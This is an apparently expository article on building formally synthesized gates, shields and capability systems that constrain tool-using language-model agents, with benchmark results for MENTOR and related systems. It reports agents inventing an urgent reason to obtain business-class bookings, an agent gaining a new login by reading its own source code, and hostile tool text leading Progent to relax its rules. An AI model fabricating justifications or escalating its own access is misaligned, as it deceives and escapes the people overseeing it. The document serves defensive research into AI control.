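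### When no gate exists

The gate also accepts a session in which the assistant releases nothing. If the company wants the work done, it can require a release by adding `F publish`. Finishing from Ready or Ready+ is then no longer compliant, so the rounds change. Settled still joins in round 1, Failed+ in round 2 and Published+ in round 3. Ready+ joins in round 4, because the assistant can publish from there. Ready never joins, because publishing from it leads to Published, which is losing, and the person can refuse every request for a rollback approval.

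The session starts in Ready, so the specification is unrealizable. Because this kind of game always has a winner, the program can also return a winning strategy for the environment. Here that strategy is to refuse every rollback request, which shows the company where the problem is.

The company could give up one of its requirements. An existing approach looks for the largest or most valuable set of requirements that one strategy can guarantee, and here it would keep R1 to R3 and drop `F publish`. According to *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), this approach can achieve less total value than is possible. Suppose the company wants the assistant either to publish an approved release or to file a report on a refused one. The person decides which is possible, so the assistant can't guarantee either result individually, but it can always achieve one of them. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* optimizes the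 total value of the requirements that the strategy will achieve, and lets users give each one a weight.

Another option is a best-effort strategy, meaning that no other strategy succeeds against all the same environments and at least one more. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) notes that best-effort strategies always exist, even when winning ones don't. For `F publish`, best effort would mean asking for the approvals and publishing if they arrive. That seems a reasonable standard for getting work done, but it is a poor one for R1, where the company wants a guarantee and can have one.

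### Assuming that the person answers

The company can also keep all its requirements and state what it expects of the environment. The strategy then has to win only against environments that meet the assumption. Suppose the company assumes that the person eventually grants every rollback request:

`G(ask_rollback → F approve_rollback)`

From Failed, the assistant can now ask, wait for the approval and roll back. Failed, Published and Ready therefore become winning states. The specification with `F publish` becomes realizable, and the gate no longer requires a rollback approval before the release. But the guarantee depends on a person answering and approving the rollback. The company can try to arrange that with an on-call rota, but the synthesis program cannot check it.

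If the assumption is written into the formula as a plain implication, "if the assumption holds, then the requirements hold", the assistant can satisfy the formula on finite traces without meeting the requirements, because it decides when the trace ends. Suppose the assistant publishes, the check fails, and it asks for a rollback. The person doesn't answer immediately, so the assistant finishes the session, and the trace contains a request without an approval. This makes the assumption false and the implication true, so the controller has complied with the formula while customers have the broken version.

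*Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) closes this loophole. The system may stop only when the requirements hold, and if it never stops, the infinite run must violate the assumption. Under this definition, the assistant must wait for the person. The paper proves that a plain implication still determines realizability correctly when the assumption is a safety formula, provided every "next" in it becomes a "weak next".

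An assumption can also be false. If the company assumes `G ¬fail`, that checks never fail, synthesis becomes easy because nobody ever needs a rollback. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how the standard construction handles a violated assumption. The game moves to a "paradise state", which counts as won whatever the system does next. A gate built this way could let the assistant publish ten unapproved versions after the first failed check. It is safer to keep R1 and R2 outside the implication, so that they hold unconditionally, and to make only R3 and `F publish` depend on the assumption.

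Some assumptions can't hold against every strategy of the system. For example, no environment can enforce "Someone always requests approval before a release", because requesting approval is the assistant's own move. The set of environments that the strategy must beat is then empty, so every strategy wins. A program should therefore check that the environment can enforce an assumption before using it.

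### Assumptions about other agents

The environment may contain other agents, and then the useful assumptions concern how those agents make their choices. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis*, give each agent a goal in temporal logic and an assumption about the strategies of the others. Suppose a second agent operates the company's rollback service. The expression

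`Enforce₁(φ₁, Enforce₂(φ₂))`

stands for all strategies with which agent 1 guarantees φ₁, provided that agent 2 uses a strategy that guarantees φ₂ against everyone. Agent 2 may have assumptions of its own. If the rollback service works only when requests are well formed, the expression becomes `Enforce₁(φ₁, Enforce₂(φ₂, Enforce₁(ψ)))`, where ψ says that agent 1 sends well-formed requests.

This approach doesn't require access to an agent's internal strategy, so it suits language models. Aminof and colleagues construct a "guardrail automaton" from such an expression. The automaton reads the session's history and raises an alarm when no permitted strategy could have produced it. In the release game, no strategy that guarantees R1 to R3 publishes from Ready, so a guardrail would flag the release immediately, even though the check might pass. The shortest flagged history also shows which move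 was at fault.

The guardrail cannot detect violations of a duty that has no deadline. If agent 1 must eventually do something and the run has no end, every finite history is consistent with a strategy that does it later.

Assumptions are harder to handle when they are mutual, meaning that each agent relies on the other to follow its specification and each specification includes that reliance. If agent 1 may use more strategies, agent 2 has more to guard against, so fewer of its own strategies work. Computing the two sets of strategies in turn can therefore oscillate forever. To avoid this, Aminof and colleagues don't allow an expression to occur inside its own assumption. They prove theorems but present no implementation or experiments.

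### What the computation costs

Synthesis for LTL and LTLf is 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the running time is doubly exponential in the formula's length *n*, so it can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. That is about 4 billion for *n* = 5 and about 18 quintillion for *n* = 6. The nested assumptions of Aminof and colleagues don't increase this worst-case complexity.

For LTLf, translating the formula into an automaton takes the most computation. Solving the resulting game can be fast. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses the fact that a safety game can be solved in time proportional to its number of states plus transitions.

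Restricting the formulas avoids the worst case. The best-known restricted form is GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Its assumptions and guarantees may contain starting conditions, rules that relate one step to the next, and goals that must recur forever. Solving a GR(1) game takes time polynomial in the number of game states. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) covers an even simpler case, with only a starting condition and a rule for each step, which can be solved in time linear in the number of transitions and in the size of the formula. R1 and R2 fit this form if the game stores one bit for each approval, since R1 then becomes a rule that the assistant publishes only when the corresponding bit is set.

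The number of states can still be a problem, because it doubles with every independent yes-or-no fact. Twenty facts give about a million states, and 40 give about a trillion. Tools avoid listing them one by one. Zhu and De Giacomo's program represents sets of states as Boolean formulas, and the number of variables it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Most tools also search backward from the goal, as in the table, which can waste time on states that no session ever reaches. *LTLf Synthesis as AND-OR Graph Search* (2022) treats the problem as a search through a graph instead.

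In practice, many specifications are manageable. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) used synthesis to generate test material for language models from the specifications of SYNTCOMP, a synthesis competition. Each sample took seconds on one processor core. This is encouraging for a gate, since a company has to synthesize it only when its rules or tools change. But benchmark results are weak evidence of how synthesis would handle a company's whole rulebook, and four rules with one release are a very small specification.

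### Shields

Classical synthesis constructs the entire program, so it needs a specification of everything the program should do. Bloem and colleagues point out that writing this specification can be as hard as writing the program. They proposed synthesizing only a shield, a component that attaches to an existing design and enforces a few critical properties. The shield changes the design's output only when necessary, and as little as possible. Shielding is attractive for language models because synthesizing the shield doesn't require analysing the design.

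Their example is a traffic light where a highway meets a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time. Both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and the light must not switch directly from green for one road to green for the other. The real controller might also coordinate with other lights and react to sensors, the time of day and the weather, but the specification includes none of that. The tool generated a shield for these properties in a fraction of a second.

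A shield intervenes when the design is about to leave the winning region, because by the time a forbidden state is next, it may be too late to avoid it, as with the failed release. Hardware shields also have to correct a wrong output instantly, because they can't stop the clock. A gate for tool calls is less constrained, since it can refuse a call and wait for another.

Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Their water-tank example shows how a shield takes later steps into account. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Opening the valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, while between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out. After every change, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three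 seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank to the limit. The synthesis program derived the 93-litre threshold, which was not in the specification, from a game with 602 states.

The shield needs a model of the environment for this, but the model can be coarse. It has to include every behaviour that can occur, or the guarantee fails. It can also include behaviours that can't occur, in which case the shield remains safe but will block more than it has to.

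Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible given the model. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, allowing that action could lead to a violation that no later choice can rule out. Since a better algorithm won't help, a company that considers its gate too strict has to weaken the rules or supply a more precise model.

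A shield can either remove unsafe actions from the available options before the agent chooses, or check the agent's choice and replace it if necessary. For a language model, these correspond roughly to hiding a tool and refusing a call. Silently replacing a tool call with a safe one would be risky, since the substitute might have nothing to do with the task.

More recent shields can take probability into account. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to satisfy a temporal formula with at least a chosen probability. The method needs only a set that contains the true probabilities of events, and it can learn such sets from samples. A company could use it to allow a release without advance rollback approval if a failed check followed by a refusal were rare enough. This makes sense for ordinary faults but less so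 for prompt injection, because an attacker can study the gate and produce the rare case on purpose.

### Supervisory control

Control engineers developed a closely related theory from the 1980s onward, starting with the work of Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham. They call the system under control the plant and the controller the supervisor. The supervisor can disable some of the plant's events, called controllable, but not the others, called uncontrollable. Much like a gate on an agent, the supervisor restricts which events can occur next but doesn't select among them.

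Ehlers and colleagues illustrate this with a coffee machine that can grind, brew and pour. The supervisor cannot prevent a customer from pressing the button, so the button press is uncontrollable. The machine may follow either of two recipes: one grind followed by two brews, or two grinds followed by three brews. After one grind, the supervisor allows both another grind and a first brew, which leaves the choice of recipe to the machine. After the first brew, the supervisor disables grinding until the next cup.

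Supervisory control uses a different standard for finishing a task. A supervisor is non-blocking if the plant can always complete its task by some path, even one that may depend on favorable events. In the release game, the person might still approve the rollback after several refusals, so a non-blocking supervisor would allow the assistant to publish from Ready, which the synthesized gate forbids. The difference disappears if the model treats a refusal as final. A failed check followed by a refusal then leaves no path to a compliant ending, and the supervisor can't disable either event, so it has to disable `publish`.

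The two theories are otherwise close enough that Ehlers and colleagues could translate the basic non-blocking problem into a form of reactive synthesis. Their translation adds a model of the plant and requires the controller to permit as much as possible, whereas ordinary synthesis only has to find one winning strategy.

### Leaving the agent free while a duty is open

A gate should permit every compliant way of doing the task, since the agent may have good reasons for its choices. For safety properties, the unique best gate allows exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region. Every winning strategy stays in that region, so the gate excludes none of them, and anything it allows is safe.

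Obligations have no such answer in general. In Failed+, the assistant must roll back, but it might sensibly read one or more logs first. A gate that allows at most ten actions before the rollback rules out a compliant session that takes eleven, while a gate with no limit lets the assistant read logs forever. Zhu and De Giacomo prove this for the formula `F b`, where the system controls `b`. Any winning set of choices must limit the delay before `b`, but a limit one step longer would also win.

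Their solution uses two sets of permitted actions. The deferring set contains every action that stays in the winning region. The non-deferring set contains only actions that bring the game closer to its goal, measured by the round numbers in the table. In Failed+, reading a log is a deferring action, and only the rollback is non-deferring. Every winning strategy follows the deferring set for a while and eventually switches to the non-deferring one. On 391 realizable benchmarks that Zhu and De Giacomo's tool could solve within five minutes, computing both sets took only slightly longer than computing a single strategy.

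This leaves open when to switch. The table suggests a simple rule for an agent with a limited number of actions. Failed+ is two steps from a compliant ending, so the gate can permit other work until two actions remain and then require the rollback, although it still can't make the assistant propose it.

Strategy templates handle the same problem for runs that never end. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe a large set of winning strategies by attaching three kinds of condition to the moves of a game:

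- The system must never take an unsafe move.
- It may take a co-live move only finitely often.
- If the run keeps returning to the states where a live group of moves starts, the system must keep taking moves from that group.

A live group doesn't specify when to act, so the system can delay a duty without abandoning it. Templates are also easy to change. When a company adds a requirement, the program can often combine the new template with the old one. If one move in a live group stops working, the system may be able to use another without solving the game again. Sometimes the conditions conflict and the program has to recompute, and the method can miss a solution that exists. But in tests on 1,400 benchmark games, it found the complete winning region every time.

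*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) turns these templates into shields that work on a finished learned policy. Earlier shields of this kind mostly enforced only safety, but these also shift the policy's probabilities towards actions that fulfil a duty. The operator can adjust the strength of this shift during the run. For example, a robot can follow its learned policy while its battery is full and be steered more strongly towards the charging station as the battery runs down.

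Agent sessions end, so a requirement to eventually act must have a deadline. MENTOR, the system by Anand and colleagues, therefore combines the templates with its hold on the agent's request to finish.

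## A synthesized shield tested on language-model agents

Most of the shields described so far protect machines for which engineers had already written rules in logic, but an office agent usually works under a manual written for people. In October 2026, Anand and colleagues reported testing MENTOR, their system for generating a gate from such a manual, with six language models acting as agents.

The running example is a company's travel manual. A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and mentions no urgent need. Under the manual, the agent must check the distance before it books anything. It must then book the trip, by plane if the route is 500 km or longer. It may book business class only if the user has an urgent reason and no economy seat is left.

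### From the manual to a game

Claude Opus 5 translates the manual in a loop with three roles, a translator, an evaluator and an orchestrator, and the loop compares the draft rules with test traces. Rules about order become temporal formulas. For a route from *x* to *y*, the distance rule is:

`G(book(x, y) → O check_distance(x, y))`

The duty to book a flight is `F booked_flight_ok(x, y)`. Only a successful booking satisfies it, so a failed attempt leaves the duty open. Rules about the contents of a call become constraints for an SMT solver. The business-class rule is:

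`class ≠ business ∨ business_allowed(x, y)`

Here `business_allowed` is true only if the session so far contains both an urgent reason and a report that economy is full. MENTOR stores each rule with the sentence it came from in the manual.

The temporal formulas define a game in which each position is a residual formula, the same kind of rewritten formula that the monitor for R1 used. The strategy template for this game marks the unsafe and progressing calls at each position. At the start of the Chicago trip, `book_train`, `book_flight` and `done` (the request to finish) are unsafe, and `check_distance` is progressing. Once the agent has found that the distance is at least 500 km, `book_flight` becomes the progressing call. The formulas use variables for the route, so solving the game once per manual is enough for every trip.

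### One trip, call by call

The formulas refer to events with fixed names and values, but the user writes ordinary prose. Before the agent's first call, a second language model, the labeller, therefore converts the request into the artificial event `request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class=business, urgent=false)`. This event activates the duty to book the route.

If the agent begins with `book_train`, MENTOR blocks the call and returns a message that names the call, quotes the rule about distances, and proposes `check_distance` with both cities filled in. The agent makes that call and MENTOR allows it. The tool returns free text, so the labeller picks one label from a short list in the specification, here "≥ 500 km", and the game moves to its next position. A booking is still due, so MENTOR adds a reminder to the tool's output and suggests a call that would make progress.

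The agent may now book a flight, but a request for business class breaks the constraint on arguments. The solver searches for values that satisfy the constraint, and MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy. After a successful booking, no duty remains, so MENTOR accepts `done`.

A weak model may not follow advice given as text. For open-weight models, MENTOR can also change the probabilities from which the model draws its next token. It rules out tokens that can lead only to unsafe tool names, so the shared beginning of `book_flight` and `book_train` stays available whenever either is safe. It also raises the probability of tokens that continue a progressing call. In the experiments, MENTOR first added 0.5 to a token's probability, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. The amount added grew each time the agent did not choose the call. If MENTOR changes no other token, the first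 increase raises a probability of 10% to (0.1 + 0.5) / 1.5, or 40%. This version handles each argument separately and can let through a bad combination, so the ordinary check still runs on the finished call.

### What is certain and what depends on a model

The gate's decisions are deterministic given the formulas and the labels. The gate won't run a call that the template marks unsafe or whose arguments break a constraint, even if an attacker has taken over the agent.

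But *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that some guardrails meant to be deterministic still rely on language models to write their specifications or to execute them. MENTOR does both. No proof shows that the formulas match the manual. If Opus 5 omits the rule about business class, the gate enforces the other rules but doesn't stop the agent from booking a business-class seat. If the labeller marks a request as urgent when it isn't, half of the condition for business class is wrongly satisfied.

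MENTOR enforces duties less strongly than prohibitions, because the text version can't make the agent propose a booking and the token version only makes the agent more likely to propose one. On one benchmark, MENTOR stopped refusing `done` after 25 calls, even if duties were still open. Anand and colleagues say it isn't suitable where the agent has to talk with people, because it checks only tool calls.

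### Results on two benchmarks

The main tests used a benchmark by the same four researchers, described in *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026). For this benchmark, a language model reads part of a manual, invents a task and writes checks for the agent's trace. One check fails any agent that orders a new monitor when the warehouse has one in stock. The model separately writes a formal description of the same passage, and an SMT solver looks for short traces on which the checks and the description conflict. The system tries to repair these conflicts automatically and falls back on a person if it can't. This should catch many mistakes, but not a misreading that appears in both the checks and the description.

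MENTOR's tests used 191 tasks across four MANTRA domains. Agents attempted each task five times, and the main score is the share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded. This measure is demanding, since an agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt would score only 59%. The next table gives the results for two commercial models with text feedback, in percent with standard errors.

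| Domain | Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 47 | 62 ± 7 | 77 ± 6 | 64 ± 7 | 72 ± 7 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 43 | 49 ± 8 | 63 ± 7 | 58 ± 8 | 72 ± 7 |
| Retail | 57 | 21 ± 5 | 40 ± 7 | 23 ± 6 | 26 ± 6 |
| Airline | 44 | 34 ± 7 | 61 ± 7 | 55 ± 8 | 64 ± 7 |

All eight scores rose, but Haiku's three-point gain on the retail tasks could easily be chance. If we treat the scores with and without MENTOR as independent samples, only GPT-5.4 mini's gains on retail and airline exceed twice the standard error of the difference. A task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive.

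Part of the improvement is consistency. On the airline tasks, Haiku succeeded in 67% of single attempts both with and without MENTOR, but with MENTOR it completed more tasks in all five attempts. On the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, where the agent treats patients, the share that GPT-5.4 mini solved at least once in five attempts fell from 95 ± 3% to 86 ± 5% with MENTOR. A rule that is wrong or too strict could cause this, because a deterministic gate blocks the same good solution every time.

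The second benchmark, AgentOrca, is an earlier version of SOPBench, on which Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent. The agents here were open-weight models, and the weaker ones gained much more. The table again shows the percentage of tasks with five successes.

| Agent | Bank: alone | Text | Tokens | Healthcare: alone | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 ± 0 | 76 ± 6 | 43 ± 7 | 0 ± 0 | 85 ± 6 | 59 ± 8 |
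| Gemma 4 E4B | 33 ± 7 | 80 ± 6 | 67 ± 7 | 15 ± 6 | 82 ± 6 | 74 ± 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37 ± 7 | 80 ± 6 | 63 ± 7 | 23 ± 7 | 92 ± 4 | 79 ± 7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82 ± 5 | 90 ± 4 | 84 ± 5 | 87 ± 5 | 92 ± 4 | 90 ± 5 |

Llama 3.1 went from failing every bank task at least once to completing three quarters of them every time. On MANTRA, it often did not follow the text feedback, and changing its token probabilities worked better. One task required it to check the inventory and then give food to a patient with low magnesium. When Llama tried to hand over milk without checking, MENTOR blocked the call and returned a message to check the inventory first. Llama made other calls, tried the milk again, and ran out of calls with the patient untreated. With its token probabilities changed instead, it checked the inventory, found cheese and gave that to the patient. One possible reason for the difference between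 the benchmarks is the call limit. AgentOrca runs allowed 200 calls, and MENTOR could refuse `done` throughout, whereas MANTRA runs ended after 40 calls.

The unshielded scores also call for some caution. Without a shield, Qwen3 scored 45 ± 7% on the 47 Operations tasks in the main results but 28 ± 7% on the same tasks in a separate comparison of labellers, a difference as large as many of the gains from shielding.

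Anand and colleagues left a third benchmark, SOP-Bench (unrelated to SOPBench), out of the main results because its scorer doesn't check the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-intake tasks, the agent has to look up details such as insurance status and use them to register the patient. In 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 runs scored as successful, the registration didn't match the details looked up.

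### Why blocked agents got stuck

Anand and colleagues also ran three other gates on MANTRA:

- *AgentSpec* (2025) defines rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule can, for instance, require a user's confirmation when a payment exceeds a threshold.
- *Progent* (2025) restricts tools with allow and forbid rules, which a language model writes for the user's request and can update during the run.
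- *DynaGuard* (2025) trains a model to judge behaviour against a written policy and explain any violation.

MENTOR's translation loop generated AgentSpec's rules, so a weaker translator can't explain AgentSpec's results. The following table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded with Qwen3 as the agent.

| Gate | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
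| None | 62 ± 6 | 48 ± 7 | 31 ± 5 | 46 ± 7 |
| AgentSpec | 71 ± 6 | 54 ± 6 | 47 ± 5 | 51 ± 7 |
| Progent | 66 ± 6 | 45 ± 7 | 33 ± 5 | 45 ± 7 |
| DynaGuard | 34 ± 6 | 47 ± 7 | 31 ± 6 | 37 ± 7 |
| MENTOR, text | 80 ± 5 | 78 ± 6 | 53 ± 6 | 75 ± 6 |
| MENTOR, tokens | 70 ± 6 | 68 ± 5 | 57 ± 6 | 70 ± 7 |

MENTOR didn't win everywhere. With the stronger Qwen3.6 on the Operations tasks, AgentSpec reached 84 ± 5% and MENTOR's text version 79 ± 5%.

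The traces show what went wrong with the other gates. In the business-class task, the booking tool rejects the first request and returns a message that business class requires an urgent reason. Unshielded agents often responded by inventing one. Progent's rules accepted any valid travel class, so it caught neither the request nor the invented reason. AgentSpec blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. MENTOR blocked the request before the tool could prompt for a reason, and suggested economy. One agent invented an urgent need anyway, and MENTOR blocked that attempt because the user's request didn't mention one.

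An agent whose call is refused with no hint about the next step often tries the same call again. DynaGuard explains its refusals, and in its own paper such explanations helped a small model correct its answers on an instruction-following test. On one MANTRA airline task, however, its explanation was wrong. It blocked 50 calls in a row by Gemma 4, including harmless lookups, because the agent hadn't obtained the user's confirmation, which the manual required only for certain actions. DynaGuard's judge received only the calls that had run, so it had no record of its earlier refusals and repeated the same explanation.

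Progent had trouble with rules that depend on earlier results. An agent in the Operations domain may install software only after a vulnerability scan and other checks, so an `install_software` call should be blocked until those checks pass and allowed afterward. Progent can make that change only if its language model rewrites the rules mid-run. Across all runs in the domain, a call went from blocked to allowed only once. These rewrites are also a security risk. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool result may cause Progent to relax its rules.

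These cases are a good argument for guidance, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the systems also differ in other ways. For example, AgentSpec reads free text with fixed keywords and patterns, while MENTOR uses a language model.

### Changing the translator and the labeller

The gate's performance depends heavily on the models used with it. Anand and colleagues had several models translate the same manuals and counted the tasks on which all three attempts succeeded. Qwen3 did this on 64 ± 7% of the Operations tasks with Opus 5's rules, but on only 34 ± 7% with the rules from two of the other translators.

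A poor labeller can be worse than no gate. On the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, Qwen3 scored 80 ± 6% on the three-attempt measure with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, and 70 ± 7% with the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini. With each of five open-weight labellers that had no special training, it scored 7% or less. Without a gate, Qwen3 scored 33 ± 7% in the main results, which used the harder five-attempt measure. The choice of labeller made little difference on the retail tasks, so a company can't assume that a labeller that works well with one manual will work well with another.

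Anand and colleagues found that fine-tuning on GPT-4.1's labels helped a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. On domains it hadn't seen, its results were often close to GPT-4.1's. But with Gemma 4 as the agent on the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, the five-attempt score was 58 ± 8% using Qwen3-4B, versus 79 ± 6% using GPT-4.1.

The shield is inexpensive to use and adds little delay. The translation used a Claude subscription at $100 a month, and GPT-4.1's labels cost between 0.3 and 1.2 cents per task. On the Operations tasks, Llama 3.1 averaged 0.59 seconds per proposed call without a gate and 0.73 seconds with text feedback. The average was 3.0 seconds with DynaGuard and 30.7 seconds with Progent.

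Time per call doesn't account for the extra calls, though. On the airline tasks, Qwen3 on its own proposed 3.1 calls per task, compared with 4.2 with text feedback and 14.2 with the token version. Multiplying by the average time per call gives about 58, 70 and 204 seconds per task. Some of the extra calls are steps that the agent had wrongly skipped.

### Shields that start from plans, Petri nets and logs

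A plan can also guide the agent. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a branching plan for each task, and a program verifier tries to prove that every path through it obeys the rules. If a plan cancels a flight without checking whether the passenger has already flown, it fails verification before any tool runs. During the session, a monitor blocks forbidden calls, and the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan.

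SOTERIA had no violations on 207 tasks with any of four models. This was expected because the monitor enforces the same specifications that He and colleagues used to count violations, and they corrected and added specifications while auditing the results. The task results are more informative. Haiku 4.5 completed 70% of the airline tasks in τ²-bench without a violation when using SOTERIA, compared with 30% for the best alternative. With Gemini 3 Flash, the rate was 38% using verified plans without the monitor and 62% when the monitor could also block actions.

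SOTERIA checks a plan that a model has written. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) instead synthesize the gate itself, for an agent much like the release assistant. They describe the agent's work as a Petri net, a diagram in which actions consume and produce marks. An approval is one mark, and a deployment consumes it, so each deployment needs its own approval. The gate cannot control tool results, human decisions or incidents.

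The synthesis exposed a flaw in the deployment process. If a rollout finishes by itself once started, the gate can't stop the new version from going live when an incident freezes all releases partway through. A safe gate would then have to refuse every deployment. Gu and Zhu fixed this by splitting the rollout in two, with a final `publish` step that the gate can refuse. Their proof requires that the model is accurate and that nothing bypasses the gate. The net must also classify every harmful outcome as forbidden.

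Gu and Zhu also account for refusals, since each one requires another call to the language model. The least restrictive gate doesn't always produce the fewest refusals. Suppose an agent has run its tests but not its security scan, and asks to deploy with a probability of 90% each time. The gate will refuse nine times on average before the agent proposes the scan. Requiring the scan before the tests avoids this situation, and in Gu and Zhu's model it reduces refusals overall once that probability exceeds 43/60, or about 72%.

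In Gu and Zhu's simulations, their gate prevented every unauthorized deployment and every task still finished. But the agent was a script that moved on to its next step after a refusal. They acknowledge that a language model may give up instead, and MENTOR's experiments show how often a blocked model gets stuck.

A repair may also have to pass through states that are still faulty. *SiLR* (2026) argues that a gate can deadlock such a repair if it accepts only actions with a fully acceptable result. *SiLR* simulates each proposed action and compares the violations before and after.

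Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, use logs to estimate how an agent's environment behaves. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder, and lists the possible results of each call. The program then calculates the highest probability of irreversible harm for any agent and any probabilities consistent with the logs, and removes permissions until that risk is within a chosen limit. This bound holds for any agent behind the gate, so a company can replace its model without repeating the calculation. In a file-system sandbox, seven agents, six of them built on open-weight models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes.

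The bound assumes that the chosen facts capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. It also needs a lot of data for rare harms. Suppose a call has two possible results, one of them harmful, and the system has 100 combinations of state and call to estimate. If the harm never occurs in 1,000 logged uses, Baheri and Wei's formula at 95% confidence still allows a risk of about 6% per call. Lowering that to 1% would take about 41,000 uses without harm.

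## Capabilities: giving an agent only the authority a task needs

The gates described so far let an agent do almost anything, blocking only the calls that break a rule. A company can also start with an agent that can do nothing and grant it rights one at a time.

### Access lists and capabilities

Most operating systems store the permission table of Anderson's reference monitor by resource, so each file has an access-control list of the users who may read or write it. When a program tries to open a file by name, the system checks the file's list for the user the program runs as.

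A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. Dennis and Van Horn introduced the term in their 1966 paper *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, which described a hypothetical operating system where each computation had its own protected list of capabilities. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, they wanted one mechanism for sharing, protection, debugging and naming objects.

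Access lists give a program ambient authority, meaning that it can use all its rights on any request because of who it runs as. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic example of the danger, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users of Tymshare's compiler could name a file for debugging output, and one of them named the system's billing file. Users had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the access check passed and the compiler overwrote the billing records. A set of UT Austin lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, traces the mistake to the compiler having authority from both the user and the system. The compiler couldn't indicate which authority it was using. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no user had one for the billing file.

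An agent is in the same position as the compiler. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) point out in *Authority Is Not a String* that the program running a coding agent has the user's privileges, while the model picks the names of the files and commands. Anyone who can influence the model can therefore use those privileges.

### A right to release one build

If the release assistant has ordinary login details for the release service, it can publish any build at any time, so enforcing R1 requires a gate that records approvals. Alternatively, the assistant can have no login details. When a person approves a release, the approval service creates a capability to publish that exact build, identified by its cryptographic hash, once within the next hour. The assistant can't publish before approval because the capability doesn't exist yet, and approval for version 2.4 doesn't let it publish version 2.5.

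The approval service has the right to publish any build and gives the assistant a narrower right. This narrowing is called attenuation. The assistant can delegate its capability to a helper agent that does the upload, and can narrow it further but not widen it. If the person notices a mistake before the capability is used, they can revoke it, provided that the release service checks at each use that the capability is still valid.

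With capabilities, the company specifies the rights a task needs and doesn't have to write rules forbidding anything else. Under ambient authority, someone has to foresee each harmful action and forbid it. The deny rule for `git push`, for example, missed `git -C . push`. Capabilities also make mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets to grant a right the task needs, the work stops immediately, whereas a missing deny rule can go unnoticed until it causes damage.

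Capabilities don't enforce R3, because an assistant with the right to roll back may not use it. But they can resolve the conflict between R2 and R3 if the person approves one package containing the rights to publish a build and to roll back that same build. The assistant then starts in the state from which the synthesized gate allows publication.

R4 is harder because the assistant needs to read the customer export and to publish release notes, but doing both is a violation.

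### When harmless rights combine

In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied whether a program can check in advance that a set of rights is safe. They used a table like Anderson's and a fixed list of commands. Each command tests for certain rights in certain cells, and then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't have it before.

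They proved that no algorithm can decide whether a right can leak for every table and every list of commands. In their proof, the table's cells store the tape of a Turing machine, the commands carry out its steps, and the right leaks exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always detect leaks would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The construction needs an unlimited supply of new rows and columns. If no command can create any, the table has finitely many states and a program can search them all, although this may take a very long time. The take-grant model, from the same period, allows creation but fixes the rules. A take right over *y* lets *x* acquire any right *y* has, and a grant right over *y* lets *x* give *y* any right of its own. In this model, an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the size of the graph of rights whether a right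 can leak.

For example, the assistant might have no right to publish but still be able to read the folder where the release service stores its key. This access amounts to a take right over the release service, so the algorithm would report that the assistant can gain the right to publish. Microsoft's agent obtained its new login in a similar way, by reading its own source code.

*From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) uses simpler rules, of the form "whoever has all of these capabilities can obtain that one". The closure of a set of capabilities is everything that can be reached from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Computing the closure takes O(*n* + *mk*) time for *n* capabilities and *m* rules with at most *k* preconditions each. The problem stays easy because the list of capabilities is fixed and the rules only add to the set.

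In Spera's example, a telephone company's agents can export account data in bulk once they can read both itemized bills and payment records. An agent that can read only the bills and one that can read only the payment records are each safe alone, but not together. Spera also presents three larger agents as individually safe, but under the paper's own rules each can reach the bulk export alone. All three can classify a customer's request, which unlocks the bills, and look up the customer, which then unlocks the payment records. People evidently make mistakes when they compute closures by hand, and a short program would have caught this one.

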